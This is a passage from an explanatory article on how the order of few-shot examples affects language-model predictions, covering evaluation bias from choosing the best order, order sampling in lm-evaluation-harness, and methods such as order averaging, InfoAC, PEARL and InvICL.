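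Another option is to measure how much results vary across orders before deciding whether to control for order. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) estimates how much each example in a prompt contributes to the result. The standard deviation across random orders was about 11% of the mean loss (a measure of prediction error), so the method ignores order. Whether 11% is small enough to ignore depends on the size of the effect being studied. If removing an example typically changed the loss by 5%, a single random order could easily hide that change.

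### The bias from reporting the best order

Suppose 24 orders are equally good, with a true accuracy of 80%, and an experimenter scores each on the same 32 labelled items. Each score has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 32) = 7.1 points.

The highest of 24 independent scores is on average 1.95 standard errors above the mean. Reporting it would overstate accuracy by up to about 14 points, so a prompt with 80% accuracy would appear to score almost 94%. This estimate uses a normal approximation, and an exact binomial calculation gives 12.5 points.

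The bias is smaller when the orders mostly agree. If the model is right under only one of any two orders on 10% of items, the best score is about 8 points too high. Using more items also reduces the bias. With 1,000 items, it is 2.5 points for independent errors and 1.4 points with 10% disagreement.

Testing the chosen order on new items removes the bias, so Li and colleagues chose an order using one set of questions and tested it on another. A report should also give the number of orders tried and their mean accuracy, so readers can see how much of the result depends on the search.

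If the order was chosen using extra labels, the result is not truly few-shot, even when the test items are new. In Perez and colleagues' tests, prompt wordings chosen on held-out labels scored 5 to 7 points higher than wordings chosen with the prompt's own examples. This was enough that a model with a tuned prompt often beat a larger model without one. An evaluation that tunes the order for one model and leaves it to chance for another could misrank the models in the same way.

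A researcher can also choose a prompt using other tasks and then apply it to a new one. Perez and colleagues treat this as a separate setting because it uses labels from those other tasks, and they argue against comparing its results directly with true few-shot results.

One experiment kept order from influencing its comparison of wordings by testing each wording with all 120 orders of the five examples and adding a different test item to each order. This took 120 predictions per wording, the same number as testing a single order on 120 items.

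### How evaluation software orders the examples

Evaluation software often draws examples at random. *Your First Task*, a guide to adding benchmarks to the widely used open-source tool lm-evaluation-harness, lists random sampling as the default. Users can instead take the first examples in the dataset or write specific examples into the configuration.

The source code in lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Class* calls the sampler again for every test question, so with the default setting, the examples and their order normally both change from one question to the next, as in the design above. The usual standard error across questions already includes the variation from both.

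The two fixed options don't have this advantage. Every question gets the same examples in the same order, so the standard error across questions doesn't measure how much the score would change with another order. Taking the first examples is particularly risky if the dataset is sorted by label, because they might all have the same label.

lm-evaluation-harness' *CLI Reference* gives 1234 as the default random seed for few-shot examples. Rerunning the same command should therefore reproduce the same prompts, which is useful for comparing two models but can't show how much the score depends on the draw. For that, the user has to change the seed.

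Similarly, most of the ready-made configurations in FlexEval, another evaluation tool, generate few-shot examples at random, according to SB Intuitions' *Configure few shot examples*.

### Are answers that change with the order more often wrong?

A model's answer is more likely to be wrong if reordering the examples changes it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested this on ten classification datasets with GPT-J and GPT-Neo in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning* (2022). They defined an item's sensitivity as the share of altered prompts that changed the predicted label.

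When only the order changed, the correlation between sensitivity and accuracy averaged −0.40 for GPT-J and −0.35 for GPT-Neo. It varied widely between datasets. For GPT-J it was −0.82 on DBPedia but only −0.09 on WikiQA, a question-answering dataset.

Part of this correlation is automatic, because an item whose answer changes with the order must be wrong in some orders, while an item with a stable answer can be right in all of them. Any model whose stable answers are mostly right will therefore tend to show a negative correlation. As Chen and colleagues note, the study is also correlational, so it can't show whether uncertainty about an item causes its answer to change.

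A model that always predicts the same label gives stable answers, so Chen and colleagues corrected for label bias before measuring the correlation. This correction roughly doubled the measured sensitivity to prompt changes on average, so a low rate of changed answers in uncorrected results can make a model look more robust than it is.

The same study also used sensitivity to decide when a model should decline to answer. The model predicted each item's label with the examples in several orders, and abstained on the items whose predictions changed most. Average F1 across different shares of items answered was 3.0 points higher on GPT-J and 1.4 points higher on GPT-Neo than when the model abstained on items where its highest label probability was low. Each additional order requires one more prediction per item.

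### Averaging predictions over orders

Averaging a model's label probabilities over all possible orders makes the prediction independent of order. This requires no retraining, but four examples have 24 possible orders, so each question takes 24 predictions instead of one. If a service returns only answers, the user can take a majority vote across orders instead, as Xiang and colleagues did with 20 orders per item.

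Rotating four examples takes four predictions per question, compared with 24 for testing every order. The orders 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123 put every example in every position once, so each example's label also comes last once. The result can still depend on which examples are neighbours, because these rotations cover only one of the six possible cycles of four examples.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) includes a proof that averaging a model's predictions over orders never increases its expected loss when the examples are independent draws from the same distribution. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label, provides a simple example. Suppose three orders give that label probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The average of their losses is 0.65, but the average probability is 0.57, which has a loss of 0.57.

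The guarantee is relative to a random order, so the best single order may still do better. It also doesn't extend to accuracy. If the correct label in a two-label task has probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 under three orders, two of the orders give the right answer, but the average of 0.43 gives the wrong one.

A user can also fit a correction to the model's predictions. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that needs no new labels because it reuses the prompt's own examples. With four labelled examples, the method can put two in the prompt, in different orders, and have the model predict the labels of the other two. It then fits a correction to those predictions, with a penalty if the corrected results differ between prompts. However, the correction is fitted on prompts with fewer examples than the user has.

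### Models that read the prompt in both directions

Xiang and colleagues ran their reordering test on left-to-right models and on prefix language models, which read the examples in both directions. The table shows the percentage of items that a model got wrong in at least one order, counting only items it answered correctly by majority vote.

| Model | Reads the examples | SST-5 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
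| Flan-T5-XL | In both directions | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | In both directions | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| Flan-UL2 | In both directions | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| Llama 7B | Left to right | 55.7 | 23.7 |
| Llama 13B | Left to right | 58.4 | 19.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | Left to right | 44.9 | 24.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | Left to right | 54.1 | 18.3 |

The models that read in both directions were much more stable than the others and about as accurate on MMLU, where their majority-vote accuracy ranged from 47.8% to 53.8%, compared with 47.6% to 55.2% for the others. On SST-5, however, the most stable model was the least accurate, at 36.4%.

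The comparison can't isolate the effect of reading direction, because the two groups also differ in training data and other aspects of their design. But measurements inside two of the models fit the explanation. When Xiang and colleagues moved an example through the prompt, the similarity between its vectors typically stayed above 0.90 in Flan-T5-XL but fell as low as about 0.55 in the 7B version of Llama 2.

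*The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a left-to-right transformer made only of attention layers can't learn to put shuffled items back in their original order, whereas one that can also attend to later positions can. Restoring the original order would make predictions independent of the shuffle, but there may be other ways to do that, so the proof doesn't rule out a left-to-right model whose predictions don't depend on order.

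### Training a model to ignore order

Xiang and colleagues say that removing the mask from a finished model would badly damage its performance without extensive retraining. Their alternative, InfoAC, keeps the mask and trains a small number of added weights. The training makes an example's vectors in early positions resemble those it has in the last position, where the model has read all the other examples. It also makes the model's final vectors similar across orders.

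Among the SST-5 items that Llama 7B got right by majority vote across orders, InfoAC cut the share it got wrong in at least one order from 56.6% to 15.9%. Majority-vote accuracy barely changed, rising from 50.1% to 51.8%. On a paraphrase task with Llama 13B, the same share fell from 50.1% to 11.7%, and majority-vote accuracy went from 72.0% to 71.8%. InfoAC adds no computation when the model answers questions, but it requires access to the weights and a round of training.

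The benefit was smaller for prompts much longer than those in training. Xiang and colleagues trained with ten examples, and when they tested Llama 7B with 50 examples, the share fell only from 64.3% to 38.5%.

In *PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a small network learns to propose example orders that increase a larger language model's error, and the language model learns to answer correctly despite them. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 13 tasks and tested it on four others, scoring how closely its text overlapped with a reference answer. The table shows the results with four examples. "Worst order" means the worst of the 24 possible orders, chosen separately for each question, which is a harsher test than using the worst fixed order for all questions.

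| Training method | Average over orders | Worst order | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 59.7 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning with shuffled examples | 57.7 | 31.8 | 25.9 |
| InfoAC | 58.6 | 33.0 | 25.6 |
| PEARL | 63.1 | 39.6 | 23.5 |

PEARL raised the worst-order score by 9.0 points and the average by 3.4, so the gap between them shrank by only 5.6 points. The model remained very sensitive to order. Shuffling the examples during training narrowed the gap by 3.2 points but lowered the average by 2.0 points.

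With four examples, PEARL raised Gemma 7B's average over the four tasks from 65.0 to 67.2 but lowered its score on a dialogue task from 71.4 to 60.7. Training took only 246 steps on a single graphics processor, and the second network isn't needed afterwards.

### Building order invariance into the model

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Invariance in In-context Learning*, change the attention mask so that the order of the examples cannot affect the answer. They point out that even a model that always gives the same output is invariant to order, so the difficulty is keeping the model accurate.

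Some earlier methods encode each example separately, which removes the effect of order but prevents the model from using information from one example when encoding another. Letting every example attend to all the others removes this limitation, but it also gives the model access to an example's label while it is learning to predict that label.

The InvICL method processes the examples twice, first encoding each one alone. In the second pass, it encodes each example again using the first-pass encodings of all the others, and the model uses these new encodings to answer the test question. Position numbers restart for every example, so they don't indicate the order of the examples.

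The main experiments fine-tuned the 0.8B GPT-2 with eight examples per prompt. In one group of tasks, random reordering changed 25% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of InvICL's. InvICL averaged 42.4 across seven groups of tasks, against 41.9 for the ordinary model, a difference too small to establish an advantage. On tasks from domains absent from training, InvICL scored 48.4 and the ordinary model 43.6. A model that let all the examples attend to one another scored lower than the ordinary model in both comparisons, at 39.4 and 40.1.

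InvICL requires about twice as many attention calculations as a left-to-right model, but the time per prediction was almost the same, at 22.0 milliseconds compared with 21.9. Doubling the input from 512 to 1,024 tokens increased memory use by 14%. The bigger drawback is that InvICL requires changing the model's attention mask and fine-tuning the model. Users of commercial services usually can't do that, so averaging over orders is more practical for them.
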